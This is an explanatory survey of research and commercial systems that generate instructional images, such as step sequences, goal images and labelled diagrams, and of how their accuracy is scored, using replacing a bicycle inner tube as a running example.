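# Can multimodal models generate accurate, original instructional images?

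## What makes an instructional image accurate, useful and original?

An instructional image helps someone carry out or understand a procedure. Examples include the drawings in a furniture leaflet, the photographs beside a recipe, and the labelled cross-sections in a repair manual. Until recently, somebody had to draw or photograph each one in advance, using their own tools and workspace, and readers had to work out how it applied to theirs. General-purpose AI models now produce these images on request for whatever task the user describes, sometimes from a photo of the user's workspace. Many of the results look convincing, but whether a person can follow them depends on several other qualities that are easy to confuse with one another.

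### Why instructions need pictures

Text conveys some practical information badly. *Generative Tutorial* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-generated guidance for physical tasks, names spatial relationships, the states of materials and tacit techniques (skills that people can perform but find hard to put into words). "Push the valve through the rim" is clear to anyone who has changed a tyre, but a beginner won't know from it which side the valve comes from, how far it should stick out or what the other hand should do. *Generating Illustrated Instructions* (Menon, Misra and Girdhar, 2023) illustrates material states with onions fried to a golden brown and the bubbles that rise from a flat tyre under water. A cook can compare the onions with a photograph more quickly and reliably than with a written description of the right shade of brown.

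Research on instruction design supports combining words with pictures. *IBES*, a paper about a tool that turns videos into assembly instructions, draws on the psychologist Allan Paivio's dual coding theory in its literature review. According to this theory, working memory processes words and pictures independently, so the two together communicate more than either does alone. Several studies have confirmed this for procedural instructions, and Van Genuchten and colleagues, cited in the review, found that adding pictures was especially helpful for procedural tasks.

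The type of picture also matters. In *Designing for Knowledge Generalization in Medical Device Instructions Among Health Care Professionals*, researchers interviewed and watched professionals who were working out how to assemble the tubing of a device called HepatiCan. The participants used labeled line diagrams to identify components and connections, and photographs to see the position, orientation, state and appearance of the same parts. One participant described checking the diagram first and then the photo "to see how it's applied". This is a qualitative study of one device, but it suggests that diagrams and photographs serve different purposes even when both depict the same object correctly.

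### Models that write and draw

A general-purpose multimodal model is an AI model that can do many different tasks and can take in and produce at least text and images. A user might ask it to explain a contract, then upload a photo of a broken bicycle chain and ask for a picture showing how to repair it.

In earlier products, the chat model rewrote the user's request as a prompt and passed it to a separate image generator, usually a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text or an image. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 worked this way inside ChatGPT. Handing the request from one model to another caused problems. The newsletter Interconnects describes users asking for no elephants and getting images with elephants in them, and notes that such faults were hard to trace when one model wrote the prompt and another drew the picture. An instruction such as "keep the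 lever away from the valve" could fail in the same way.

Native image generation means the general-purpose model produces the image itself. OpenAI added it to GPT-4o, then its main multimodal model, in March 2025. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the new generator was autoregressive, meaning it built an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it, much as a language model produces text. In its launch post, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), OpenAI said it had trained the model on images and text jointly. It argued that the model could therefore draw on its general knowledge and on the words and pictures already in the conversation. OpenAI also acknowledged that image generators of the time could produce breathtaking scenes but struggled with diagrams and other "workhorse imagery".

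Native generation does not exclude diffusion. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) describes three designs:

- One network converts images into tokens, small units comparable to fragments of words, and predicts image and text tokens alike.
- One network processes both text and images but uses diffusion to produce the image.
- A vision-language model processes the request and passes its internal representation of it, instead of a written prompt, to a diffusion component.

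*Omni-Diffusion-Distill* (2026) adds a group of models that use a form of diffusion for the text too.

Commercial systems are harder to classify. Google's developer guide, *Nano Banana image generation*, defines Nano Banana as the name for Gemini's native image generation. In OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Image generation*, a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra calls a tool that runs a dedicated image model, GPT-Image-2.5. This resembles the older two-model arrangement, although the conversation can now carry images in both directions. When OpenAI released the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, it declined to specify whether the model used diffusion, autoregression or a mixture, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). A user therefore cannot infer much about a picture's quality from the word "native" and has to examine the picture.

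### Three kinds of instructional image

A step sequence is a series of pictures, usually one for each step. Menon and colleagues set out three requirements that later work still uses in some form. Each picture must fit the overall task (goal faithfulness) and show the action or result that its own step describes (step faithfulness). The objects and setting must stay the same across pictures (cross-image consistency). In their example, they asked a 2023 image generator to illustrate a recipe for coloured ice. When they prompted it with the goal, it drew finished coloured ice for every step, including the step of adding dye to water. When they prompted it with the individual steps, it drew the right actions, but the ice changed colour between pictures and the style switched between cartoon and photograph.

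A goal image shows how things should look when one step is finished. Wu and colleagues generate these images for "unit actions", which are bounded steps with a single immediate physical aim. The image must show the right end state. If the model starts from a photo of the user's own objects and surroundings (scene-conditioned generation), it must also leave the rest of the scene unchanged. In one test, they asked a Gemini model to show a matcha mixture after someone had added it to a bowl of milk. The generated image failed both requirements, showing the drink in the matcha glass, an empty milk bowl and a second whisk that nobody had mentioned.

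A labelled diagram names the parts of something and shows how they connect. It can leave out texture, lighting and background, but it must include every connection, and each label must use the right word and point at the right part. *Spatial proximity effects on cognitive processing of multimedia learning among college students* cites a meta-analysis by Schroeder and Cenkci, which confirmed that people learn better when text is close to the graphic it explains. OpenAI lists precise text placement and layout-sensitive composition among the remaining weaknesses of its image models, and both matter more for diagrams than for photographs.

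### An inner tube in four pictures

Replacing a bicycle inner tube is a convenient test case because the job is short and safe, and most of the difficulty is spatial. Suppose the wheel is off the bicycle and the tyre is flat. Each side of the tyre has a stiff edge, called the bead, which sits inside the rim. The tube lies between the tyre and the rim, and its valve passes through a hole in the rim towards the hub.

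| Picture | What it must show | What would count as an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Free the tyre | A tyre lever under one bead, lifting it over the edge of the rim | The lever is under the tread or passes through solid metal; the tyre is still round and full; both beads are already off |
| 2. Remove the old tube | A hand drawing the limp tube out from between tyre and rim, with the valve clear of its hole | The tube comes out on the spoke side of the rim; it has loose ends and does not form a ring; it has two valves or none |
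| 3. Fit the new tube | A slightly inflated tube inside the tyre, with the valve through the rim and pointing at the hub | The valve goes through the side of the tyre or points away from the hub; the tube lies around the outside of the tyre; the tube has a twist in it |
| 4. Close the tyre (a goal image) | Both beads inside the rim all the way round, with no tube in sight | A fold of tube sits between bead and rim; part of a bead is still outside the rim; a lever is still wedged in place |

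Some errors are visible only when the pictures are compared. The tread pattern might change between pictures 1 and 4, or a disc brake might appear on a wheel that had none. Pictures 3 and 4 might each be correct but in the wrong order. If the set included a labelled cross-section, a line from the word "bead" to the tread would also be an error. The colour of the workshop wall would be an error only if the user had supplied a photo of the workshop and asked the model to keep it.

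The errors also differ in their consequences. Most viewers would miss the fold of tube in picture 4, which is a few millimetres of black rubber against other black rubber, but a cyclist who reproduced it could burst the new tube while pumping it up. An extra valve in picture 2 is much easier to notice and would probably only confuse people.

### Realism, accuracy, usefulness and originality

An instructional image is accurate if it shows the right objects in the right states, positioned correctly relative to each other, with correct labels and steps in the right order. It is useful if it helps a person do the task better, and original if it is not a copy of an existing image. Realism is how closely an image resembles a photograph. An image can have any one of these four properties and lack another.

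Developers already treat realism and accuracy separately. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, an account of the model's safety tests, presents better infographic accuracy as an improvement but lists "heightened realism" among the new safety challenges, because it could make deepfakes more convincing. The LEGO case in *Generative Tutorial* shows that an image can be realistic but inaccurate. Given an instruction to attach a black brick on top of a grey plate, the model kept much of the surrounding scene intact but joined the pieces end to end. Wu and colleagues point out that this difference is visually small but makes the picture worthless as a target for that step. The reverse is more familiar, since a plain line drawing of a valve in a rim can be correct in every respect while looking nothing like a photograph.

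Accuracy does not guarantee usefulness either. A faultless photograph of a complete bicycle, printed beside picture 3, would not show the reader where the valve goes. *Using commonly-available technologies to create online multimedia lessons* reports Levin and Mayer's classification of pictures. Decorative pictures catch attention, representational ones portray a single element of the text, organizational ones illustrate relationships, and explanative ones illustrate how a system functions. Most textbook pictures are decorative or representational, the types that help learning least. A correct picture can also hide the detail that matters. In a generated video of circuit wiring, Wu and colleagues could not check which rows an LED went into because the fingers covered it. They matched the kinds of error they had seen to six aspects of usefulness that those errors could undermine, including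 whether the result makes the end state clear, shows critical detail and stays within the requested step.

There is some evidence that an image with errors can still be useful. Wu and colleagues found at least one error in most of the images they tested. In their experiment, 24 people did tasks better with generated guidance than with clips and stills from existing tutorials, even though the generated material contained inconsistencies that required judgement. This is weak evidence that flawed pictures are useful on their own, because the participants also had videos, written steps and narration, and the researchers had chosen tasks that they thought the models could manage. A simple count of errors also doesn't distinguish errors that probably matter little to the user, like the second whisk, from those that defeat the purpose of the picture, like the fold in the tube.

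Originality is independent of realism, accuracy and usefulness. If a model reproduced a photograph from a repair manual, the image would have all three qualities but still be a copy. The picture of the misjoined LEGO pieces, made from a photo of the researchers' own table, is almost certainly original, but it is wrong. Originality has little practical value for someone with an ordinary wheel, since a good photograph from a manual would do as well. It matters when no suitable picture exists. Menon and colleagues observe that people ask language models for instructions that may not be on any webpage, such as a recipe adapted to their own diet. Even when a tutorial exists, its tools and layout may differ from the user's, so the user has to work out how to apply it.

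Many photographs already show a standard tyre change, so a new image of one reveals little about how a model would handle an unfamiliar procedure, which calls for separate tests. Outsiders also have difficulty ruling out copying. OpenAI describes the training data of GPT-Image-2.5 only in broad terms, as a mixture of public internet material and data from partners, users, trainers and researchers. Finding the source photograph can show that an image is a copy, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that the image is original, because the searcher cannot see the training data.

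## How do models produce a sequence of instructional pictures?

The most direct way to illustrate a procedure is to send each written step to an image generator as a separate prompt. The pictures tend to leave out things that the step implies but doesn't mention, and objects tend to change appearance from one picture to the next. Researchers first tackled these problems with specialised diffusion models. General-purpose models can now address them in other ways, mainly by editing existing pictures and by planning before they draw.

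### Why one prompt per step is not enough

An instruction describes an action, but an image generator needs a description of what is visible. In *Coherent Zero-Shot Visual Instruction Generation*, Phung, Ge and Huang (2024) give the example of making hot chocolate. The cook pours milk into a steel pot in step 1 and adds chocolate to the milk in step 2. Step 2 does not mention the pot, and the generator drew the milk in a glass bowl.

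*MMPlanner* (Tabassum, Guo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit changes, which the current step describes, from implicit ones, which the reader must infer from earlier steps. In one example, a bread recipe says to add butter and mix until crumbly. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, drew butter but no mixture, because only the previous step mentioned the flour. Adding the neighbouring instructions to the prompt does not reliably fix this, because the prompt then describes two different actions, and Phung and colleagues found that these could conflict.

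The changes in appearance have a different cause. Each picture starts from new random noise, so anything that the prompt leaves open can come out differently every time. When Phung and colleagues illustrated the planting of a houseplant, the pot in step 1 had a different shape and texture from the pot in steps 3 and 4. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *I²G*, express the underlying assumption as a formula. For a goal g, step texts s₁ to sₙ and pictures v₁ to vₙ, separate generation assumes that

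p(v₁, …, vₙ | g, s₁, …, sₙ) ≈ p(v₁ | g, s₁) × p(v₂ | g, s₂) × … × p(vₙ | g, sₙ)

Each picture depends on the goal and its own step, and on nothing that the model has drawn for the other steps.

Making the pictures as similar as possible would not solve the problem either, because instructions have to show change. Souček, Gatti and colleagues (2024) note in *ShowHowTo* that neighbouring video frames often differ only slightly, whereas between two instructional steps food may go from raw to cooked, or the view may move from inside to outside. A tyre, for example, has to go flat and come off the rim but still be recognisable as the same tyre.

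### Drawing every step in one image

Menon and colleagues observed that image generators are already good at keeping a single image consistent, so their 2023 system, StackedDiffusion, treats all the steps as parts of one tall image. It works on latents, the compressed grids of numbers that many diffusion models use in place of pixels. At a resolution of 256 by 256 pixels, each step picture becomes a grid of 32 by 32 cells. StackedDiffusion joins six of these into one grid 192 cells high and removes noise from all of it at once, so a bowl in one section can influence the bowl in the next. It then cuts the grid into six and converts each part into a picture.

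The text needed similar care. When Menon and colleagues joined the goal and the steps into one long string, the generator tended to ignore the goal or some of the steps. Long instructions could also exceed the limit of the text encoder, the component that converts words into numbers. They decided to encode the goal and each step separately and join the resulting embeddings (numerical representations of text), adding a code to each one to mark where a step begins and ends:

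C = [ψ(g) + Φ₀ ; ψ(s₁) + Φ₁ ; … ; ψ(sₙ) + Φₙ]

Here ψ is the text encoder, each Φ is a positional code, and C is the combined text that guides the removal of noise. The researchers fine-tuned an existing generator on illustrated WikiHow articles without needing new parameters. When someone uses the system, a language model first turns the request into a goal and a list of steps.

Menon and colleagues also had to raise the final noise level in training until no trace of the original picture remained. At the usual maximum, a large latent still retains traces of the picture, but the model starts from pure noise when it generates one.

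StackedDiffusion always produces six pictures. More than 80% of the articles in the data had six steps or fewer, so the researchers padded shorter ones with blank frames and dropped the extra steps from longer ones. A seven-step repair would lose its last step. Bi and colleagues object that such joint models have a fixed step count and become expensive as sequences grow. They train their own model on pairs of steps:

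p(v₁, …, vₙ | g, s₁, …, sₙ) ≈ the product, over all pairs i < j, of p(vᵢ, vⱼ | g, sᵢ, sⱼ)

The model learns what two pictures from the same procedure should have in common, and it treats a sequence as a series of overlapping pairs. It uses attention, the mechanism by which each part of a network's input draws information from other parts. Bi and colleagues mostly limit attention to a step and its immediate neighbours. This saves computation, but a tool that appears in step 1 and not again until step 7 is presumably less likely to look the same in both pictures.

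Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *CookAnything*, kept the idea of generating all the pictures together but allowed any number of steps. They started from a newer generator, Flux.1-dev, and from an existing technique that simply concatenates the prompts for all the steps. With that technique, features from one step leaked into others and the pictures became hard to tell apart. CookAnything assigns each instruction to its own region of the canvas and blocks attention between regions. A parallel pass processes the whole recipe without these barriers, and the system blends the two results:

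z = α · z(whole recipe) + (1 − α) · z(separate regions)

A higher α favours a common look across the sequence, and a lower one favours the details of each step.

Flux.1-dev numbers positions continuously across the canvas, which makes sense for single images but causes another problem in longer recipes. In a lamb pilaf recipe, this numbering produced a repeated picture as early as step 2 and a blurred one at step 9. Zhang and colleagues restart the numbering for every step, and their pictures of the same recipe stay distinct and sharp.

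Small ingredients still changed between pictures. In a stir-fry, carrot cubes turned into strips at step 4, and in another dish the taro vanished from beneath the chicken wings. To fix this, Zhang and colleagues encode each step twice, once alone and once with the rest of the recipe, and use a weighted average of the two encodings. The encoding with context retains the shape of the carrots even when the current step does not mention it. They designed and tested CookAnything for recipes, so its success with carrots is weak evidence of how it would draw a tyre lever or a valve.

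### Learning steps from videos

StackedDiffusion, I²G and CookAnything all start from text, so the kitchen or workshop in their pictures is an invented one. Souček and colleagues wanted the sequence to start from a photo of the user's own ingredients or tools. They needed examples of real procedures unfolding in one place, and collected them automatically from HowTo100M, a set of about 1.2 million web videos:

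1. Speech recognition software transcribes the narration and records when each sentence occurs.
2. A language model, Llama 3.1, reads the transcripts and removes videos that do not give instructions, such as product reviews, vlogs and film clips.
3. A language model extracts the steps in the style of a WikiHow guide, with an approximate time interval for each.
4. An image-text matching model selects the frame that best fits each step while keeping the frames in order. It searches up to 15 seconds beyond the interval, because people often describe an action slightly before or after they do it.

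This produced 578,000 sequences covering about 25,000 tasks, averaging 7.7 steps each. The dataset could be so large mainly because nobody had to label the frames by hand.

ShowHowTo is an adapted video diffusion model. The original model animated a still image by generating the frames that might follow it. Souček and colleagues fine-tuned it so that each new frame shows the next step of the task, which may be several minutes later. The model combines the encoded photo with the noise for every frame, and attention lets each frame use information from all the others. Each frame also has its own written instruction, which the researchers found essential for good results. They trained the model on sequences of different lengths, so it can produce from one to 15 steps.

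In *InstructionCrafter*, Okamoto, Iizuka and Fukui (2026) found that a video model fine-tuned in full on the ShowHowTo data, which comes from web videos, picked up noise, blur and stray subtitles along with the procedures. Cleaner data would help, but they considered it too costly to collect on this scale, so they controlled which parts of the model could learn.

A video diffusion model has spatial layers that determine the detail within each frame, temporal layers that connect the frames, and cross-attention layers that connect the picture to the text. InstructionCrafter freezes most of the spatial layers and trains the temporal and cross-attention layers, which cuts the trainable parameters from 1.4 billion to about 0.7 billion. Freezing the cross-attention layers too worsened both picture quality and agreement with the instructions, apparently because the model could no longer adapt its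 use of text to a series of steps.

InstructionCrafter also includes two small modules. The Consistent Adapter lets the text of each step draw on the whole list of steps and, separately, on the steps immediately before and after it. Restricting it to earlier steps worked less well. The researchers suggest that the next instruction can clarify the current one. For example, "remove the tube" makes it clear that "free the tyre" does not mean taking the wheel apart. The Context-Aware Temporal Adapter compares the text-related features of different frames and strengthens the attention between frames with similar content.

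InstructionCrafter works from text alone. Okamoto and colleagues regard ShowHowTo's need for a reference photo as a drawback, and it is one for users who have no photo. But InstructionCrafter can't show users a step carried out on their own table, which ShowHowTo was designed to do. InstructionCrafter was also trained only on sequences of two to eight steps at 256 by 256 pixels, a resolution at which a valve or a small screw would occupy very few pixels.

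### Working out the scene before drawing it

Phung and colleagues avoided training altogether. They used a language model to rewrite the instructions and an existing image generator to draw them. After each step, the language model describes the state of the scene. The prompt for the next picture combines that state with the new action:

pᵢ = aᵢ + sᵢ₋₁

For hot chocolate, the prompt for step 2 would include the instruction to add chocolate and the fact that the milk is in a steel pot. This supplies the missing information but does not specify exactly what the pot looks like. The researchers therefore let the pictures share internal features during generation, a technique that other groups had used for videos and recurring characters. When a network draws the pot in picture 3, it can use features from the pots in pictures 1 and 2.

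Unrestricted sharing creates what they call the "over-consistent" problem, in which a carrot that should be in slices keeps looking whole. To control this, the language model also fills in a matrix W that rates the similarity of every pair of steps from 0 to 1. The system adds the logarithm of the rating to the attention score before converting the scores into weights:

weights = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + log W + log M)

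Q and K are the network's internal representations of the information relevant to each part of a picture and of what the other parts contain. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and scales them to add up to 1, so adding log W in effect multiplies a picture's influence by its similarity rating. A rating of 1 leaves the influence unchanged, and one close to 0 almost eliminates it. W contains a single value for each pair of steps, so it cannot distinguish a pan that stays the same from onions that brown inside it. The mask M makes this distinction by limiting sharing to the image regions of objects that should persist. A separate segmentation model, which outlines objects in pictures, supplies the mask.

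Tabassum and colleagues rely more heavily on language. Their 2025 system, MMPlanner, first generates a picture of the finished result, then uses that picture and the written goal to list the steps. A language model then prepares each picture's description in three stages. It summarises the step with a single verb, using earlier steps as background, then describes how the objects look before and after the step, and finally writes an image description that includes the objects' state after the step. For the bread recipe, it described a bowl of crumbly mixture made from flour, salt, garlic powder and butter. A simpler prompt left out the crumbly texture and described the flour, salt and garlic powder as if they were still separate.

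A good description can still produce a poor picture. Tabassum and colleagues noticed that only some of the images generated from the same description showed a crumbly mixture. MMPlanner therefore generates several candidates and keeps the one that BLIP-2, a matching model, scores as closest to the text. It has no equivalent of Phung and colleagues' feature sharing. Two pictures can both match "a bowl of crumbly mixture" and still show different bowls, so the method should be better at getting the state of objects right than at preserving their identity.

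### What general-purpose models do instead

Native image generation made a simpler approach possible. OpenAI described GPT-4o as able to take images as inputs and transform them. A user can therefore generate a picture of a tyre lever under the bead, then ask for the same wheel with the tube coming out. The second picture starts from the first, so the prompt only has to describe the change. If the user starts with a photo instead, this becomes scene-conditioned generation.

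This depends on the model changing what the user has asked for and leaving the rest alone. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), the September 2026 release is better at both. Earlier changes are more likely to remain after later edits, and image quality does not degrade over a long series. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published in November, promises more precise editing, 50% faster generation and short GIF animations. An animation could help show a movement that is hard to infer from a still, such as rolling the last section of tyre over a rim, though OpenAI's examples are mascots and product shots.

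Google has followed a similar path with its Nano Banana models. *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images* (Alessio and Segaran, 2026) presents the December 2026 version as Google's most precise image model, with consistent characters and "durable multi-turn edits". *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing* (Keverenge, 2026) explains that changing one small detail could previously alter parts of the image that the user was happy with. The new version offers editable layers, and the Gemini app can generate up to ten images at once, though these do not necessarily show consecutive steps.

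These are developers' descriptions of their own products, and they mostly concern advertising and design, where a typical request is to put the same product against a new background. An instructional sequence usually needs the background to stay fixed while the object changes state. Progress on the commercial task probably carries over to some extent, but a model could be excellent at preserving the look of a trainer and still fail to show its laces correctly half tied.

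ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, added planning. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can reason, search the web and generate several images from one prompt. According to heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*, the model in this mode structures the visual task before drawing and can produce up to eight linked images in one pass, with consistent characters and objects. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026) reports that it can also double-check its output. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* identifies reasoning before generation as a core capability that the model shares with Google's Nano Banana Pro.

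This kind of planning covers much of what Phung and colleagues and MMPlanner assigned to a separate language model. For replacing an inner tube, the plan could establish that the old tube must come out before the new one goes in, and a web search could find what the user's type of valve looks like. But a mistake in the plan would affect every picture based on it. The system card does not explain how the eight images stay consistent. The model might generate them jointly, as StackedDiffusion does, or edit each image to make the next, and these approaches fail in different ways.

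### Predicting several steps ahead

Wu and colleagues encountered the weaknesses of repeated editing while building a prototype that displays goal images and short videos in an augmented-reality headset. The prototype generates its goal images with Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, which Neowin identifies as Nano Banana 2 in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. In the researchers' August 2026 tests, Google's newer models took an average of 12.2 seconds per image and 35.6 seconds per video.

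To avoid keeping users waiting, the prototype prepares pictures of later steps while they work on earlier ones. In a lab study, 201 of 213 goal images were ready when their step began. The researchers calculated from the timings that the median image would have arrived 31.1 seconds later if the system had sent its first request at the start of each step.

Preparing ahead means drawing a change to a scene that does not exist yet. Let I₀ be a photo of the workspace, a₁ and a₂ the next two actions, and G the image generator. With one request per step, the predicted result of both actions is

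G(G(I₀, a₁), a₂)

The inner request edits the photo to show the result of a₁. The outer one then edits that prediction as if it were a photo. The alternative is to put both instructions into a single request:

G(I₀, (a₁, a₂))

The chained version produces a picture of the intermediate state, which the user needs as a goal image for a₁ anyway. But the second request doesn't include the original photo, so the model can't recover an object that disappeared in the first edit. With a single request, the model works directly from the photo, but it has to make two changes at once, and there is no intermediate picture to check for mistakes. Wu and colleagues warn that predicting further ahead makes the system rely on imagined scenes for longer and makes accumulated errors more likely.

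Their illustration involves tidying a shelf and a tray of objects. For the tray, a₁ is to label it and a₂ is to empty it. Both ways of predicting the result went wrong:

| Approach | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Both actions in one request | G(I₀, (a₁, a₂)) | Extra gloves appeared |
| One request per action | G(G(I₀, a₁), a₂) | The kettle was missing |
| New photo after labelling | G(I₁, a₂) | The request started from the real scene, with the kettle beside the labelled tray and the contents still inside |

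The new photo, I₁, replaces the prediction as the starting point, which the researchers call regrounding. This removes any errors from earlier predictions, although the new request can still introduce others. One example cannot show whether chained or combined requests are more reliable in general, and the researchers identified the errors by eye.

Long chains of edits are risky because errors can accumulate. Suppose that each edit independently has a 90% chance of introducing no serious error, and that later edits never repair earlier ones. Two edits in a row would then be free of serious errors 81% of the time, and six only 53%. The 90% is arbitrary, and real errors are unlikely to be independent. In the inner-tube sequence, for example, if the picture of step 2 left the old valve in the rim, an error in step 3 would be much more likely, because the new valve needs the same hole. The model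 might draw two valves, or leave the old one in place as if it were the new one.

Errors in the prototype's pictures can also spread to its videos. Each demonstration begins with a picture of the starting state and ends with the goal image, so a faulty goal image leads the user towards the wrong result. Automatic checks offer limited protection. Before some requests, a vision-language model checks that the camera shows the right workspace and that the necessary objects are present and visible. When a replacement goal image arrives, a model compares it with the existing one and can keep whichever seems more useful. However, the system does not have to check the first goal image before showing it to the user, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that the comparison detects errors reliably.

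Generating the whole sequence together avoids this chain of errors. Souček and colleagues compared their method, ShowHowTo, with several editing models run in a loop, using each output as the next input. They argue that ShowHowTo produces better and more consistent pictures because it generates all the steps at once. However, the sequence is complete before the user begins, so it cannot reflect what happens along the way. Someone who cuts the vegetables too large or finds a part missing would need a new sequence, whereas a chained system can continue from a new photo.

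The photo has its own limits. The user can take it only after acting, possibly on the basis of a faulty picture, and it records their mistakes as well as their successes. It also shows only what the camera can see, so a fold of tube trapped under the bead could go unnoticed, and the next picture would still show the cyclist starting to pump.

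## How is the accuracy of instructional images scored?

Wu and colleagues found the errors in their prototype's pictures by eye. That is practical in a small test, but researchers comparing several models can have thousands of pictures to mark, so they usually rely on automatic measures. These range from comparing numerical representations of pictures and text to having another AI model grade the result. The choice of measure matters because the same pictures can score well on one and badly on another.

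### Comparing embeddings

Embeddings can represent pictures as well as text. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, converts both into lists of numbers of the same kind, so a photo of a tyre lever should end up close to the words "tyre lever". Researchers usually measure how close two embeddings a and b are by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the magnitudes ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ makes the result depend only on direction. The result is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, which suggests that they have little in common.

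No fixed cosine separates a correct picture from a wrong one, so Okamoto and colleagues compare cosines within a sequence. They count a picture vᵢ as faithful only if it is closer to its own step sᵢ than to any other step:

step faithfulness = (number of pictures whose closest step text is their own) / n

For cross-image consistency they use embeddings from DINOv3, a model that represents images without reference to text. They scale each embedding to a magnitude of 1, measure the distance d between every pair of pictures, and average the closeness over all pairs:

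closeness = 1 − d/2, where d = √(2 − 2 cos(vᵢ, vⱼ))

Identical pictures have a cosine of 1 and a distance of 0, so a model that drew the same picture for every step would get the maximum consistency score of 1, as Okamoto and colleagues acknowledge. Real frames from instructional videos averaged 0.544 on consistency. Step faithfulness does not measure consistency between pictures, so a different bicycle in every picture does not lower it. Pictures that Stable Diffusion generated one at a time scored 0.607 on faithfulness, compared with 0.354 for the real frames.

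Okamoto and colleagues combine step faithfulness (SF) and cross-image consistency (CIC) in a weighted score:

combined score = (1 + α²) × SF × CIC / (α² × SF + CIC)

The result depends on the weight α. On the ShowHowTo data, Stable Diffusion's separate pictures beat InstructionCrafter by 0.468 to 0.435 at α = 1. At α = 2, which gives consistency more weight, InstructionCrafter won by 0.460 to 0.426. The researchers chose 2, partly because they found it counterintuitive that such inconsistent pictures would win. That view is reasonable, but the formula therefore reflects a prior judgement about which pictures are better.

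A model can still get a high combined score by repeating one picture. In a four-step sequence, the repeated picture scores 1 for consistency and 0.25 for faithfulness, because it can be closest to only one step. At α = 2 its combined score is 0.625, above the 0.441 that real frames averaged on sequences of two to eight steps. The repeated picture falls below that average only at eight steps, where it scores 0.417.

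Embeddings also tend to miss errors in how objects relate to each other. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025) tested automatic measures on pairs of pictures for which people had chosen the better one. CLIPScore, which rates a picture by its CLIP similarity to the prompt, matched people's choices on 51.0% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Matching pictures to steps, scenes and tasks

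Souček and colleagues score a sequence with three matching tests. Their test set has 3,964 sequences from 200 tasks. They also score simple baselines, which make the weaknesses of each test easier to see.

| Test | What counts as correct | Random choice | Copy of the starting photo | Real video frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | The picture matches its own step better than any other step in the sequence | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
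| Scene | The most similar real picture in the test set comes from the same video | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Task | The average embedding of the sequence matches the right task out of 200 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

The researchers leave the starting photo out of the scene test so that a copy of it isn't compared with itself. A copy still scores 0.62, almost twice as much as their model, because other frames of the video show the same kitchen or workbench. It also does fairly well on the task test, presumably because the ingredients on the table show which dish is being made. The copy does poorly only on the step test, so the three scores need to appear together.

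Real frames match their own step only half the time, even though DFN-CLIP, the model that does the matching, also selected those frames for their steps. Souček and colleagues explain that objects in real frames can be small or partly hidden, and that some steps never appear on screen. Stable Diffusion's separately generated pictures scored 0.70, probably because they show what the text mentions and little else. Scoring higher than real frames is therefore not evidence that generated pictures are more accurate.

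The difficulty of a matching test also depends on the alternatives. A single picture always passes the step test because there is no other step to confuse it with. The ShowHowTo model scored 0.72 with two pictures and 0.50 with five. On the scene test it scored 0.24 for food and 0.56 for health, but the food videos contain many similar kitchens and many close-ups with no visible background. Differences in score between topics can therefore reflect the test set as much as the model.

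Matching can show that a model drew the wrong step or changed the user's kitchen. It is much less suited to finding a wrong detail. A picture of a tube with its valve pointing away from the hub would probably still match "fit the new tube" better than "free the tyre", and so would pass.

### Asking questions about the picture

Specific questions can catch such details. Liao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AIBench*, apply this approach to diagrams of the methods in AI research papers. They prepared 5,704 multiple-choice questions about 300 papers as follows:

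1. A Gemini model reads the paper's description of its method and turns it into a graph. The nodes are components, the arrows between them are flows of data, and labels group them into phases.
2. The model writes questions from this graph, with the paper's original figure as a guide.
3. Gemini answers the questions from the original figure. The researchers drop papers with low overall accuracy, and remove individual questions that a stronger model still gets wrong with the text in front of it.
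4. Human experts correct the remaining questions, make easy ones harder and add new ones.

The questions cover four levels. Component questions concern whether a part is present, and topology questions whether the arrows connect the right neighbours. Phase questions deal with larger structures such as parallel branches and feedback loops, and semantic questions with the purpose of the whole system. To score a generated diagram, a vision-language model answers from the image alone. The accuracy at level l is

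Acc(l) = (correct answers at level l) / (all questions at level l)

For the inner tube, a component question might be whether the tube has exactly one valve, and a topology question might be whether the valve passes through the rim. Scoring each level separately shows what type of error the image contains, which a cosine similarity score cannot show.

An accurate picture can still lead to wrong answers, however. The papers' original, human-drawn figures scored 82.65% on components and 57.98% on topology. Liao and colleagues suggest that human authors leave out parts that specialists take for granted. The answering model may also have failed to follow some arrows. A generated diagram can therefore outscore the original by showing everything explicitly, whether or not readers need it.

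Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KnowVis*, use yes-or-no checks to test whether pictures respect facts that the prompt leaves unstated, such as the path of light through a lens. A model judge, meaning an AI model that scores another model's output, receives the prompt, the picture and the checks, with hints about the relevant facts. For prompts about a single piece of knowledge, a picture passes only if it passes every required check:

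S = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N

Each r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so one failure makes the product 0. For open-ended prompts, the researchers average the checks instead. The product suits instructions better than the average when every check is essential. A cyclist should not follow a tyre picture that fails the check for a trapped tube, but if the picture passed the other nine checks, its average would be 90%.

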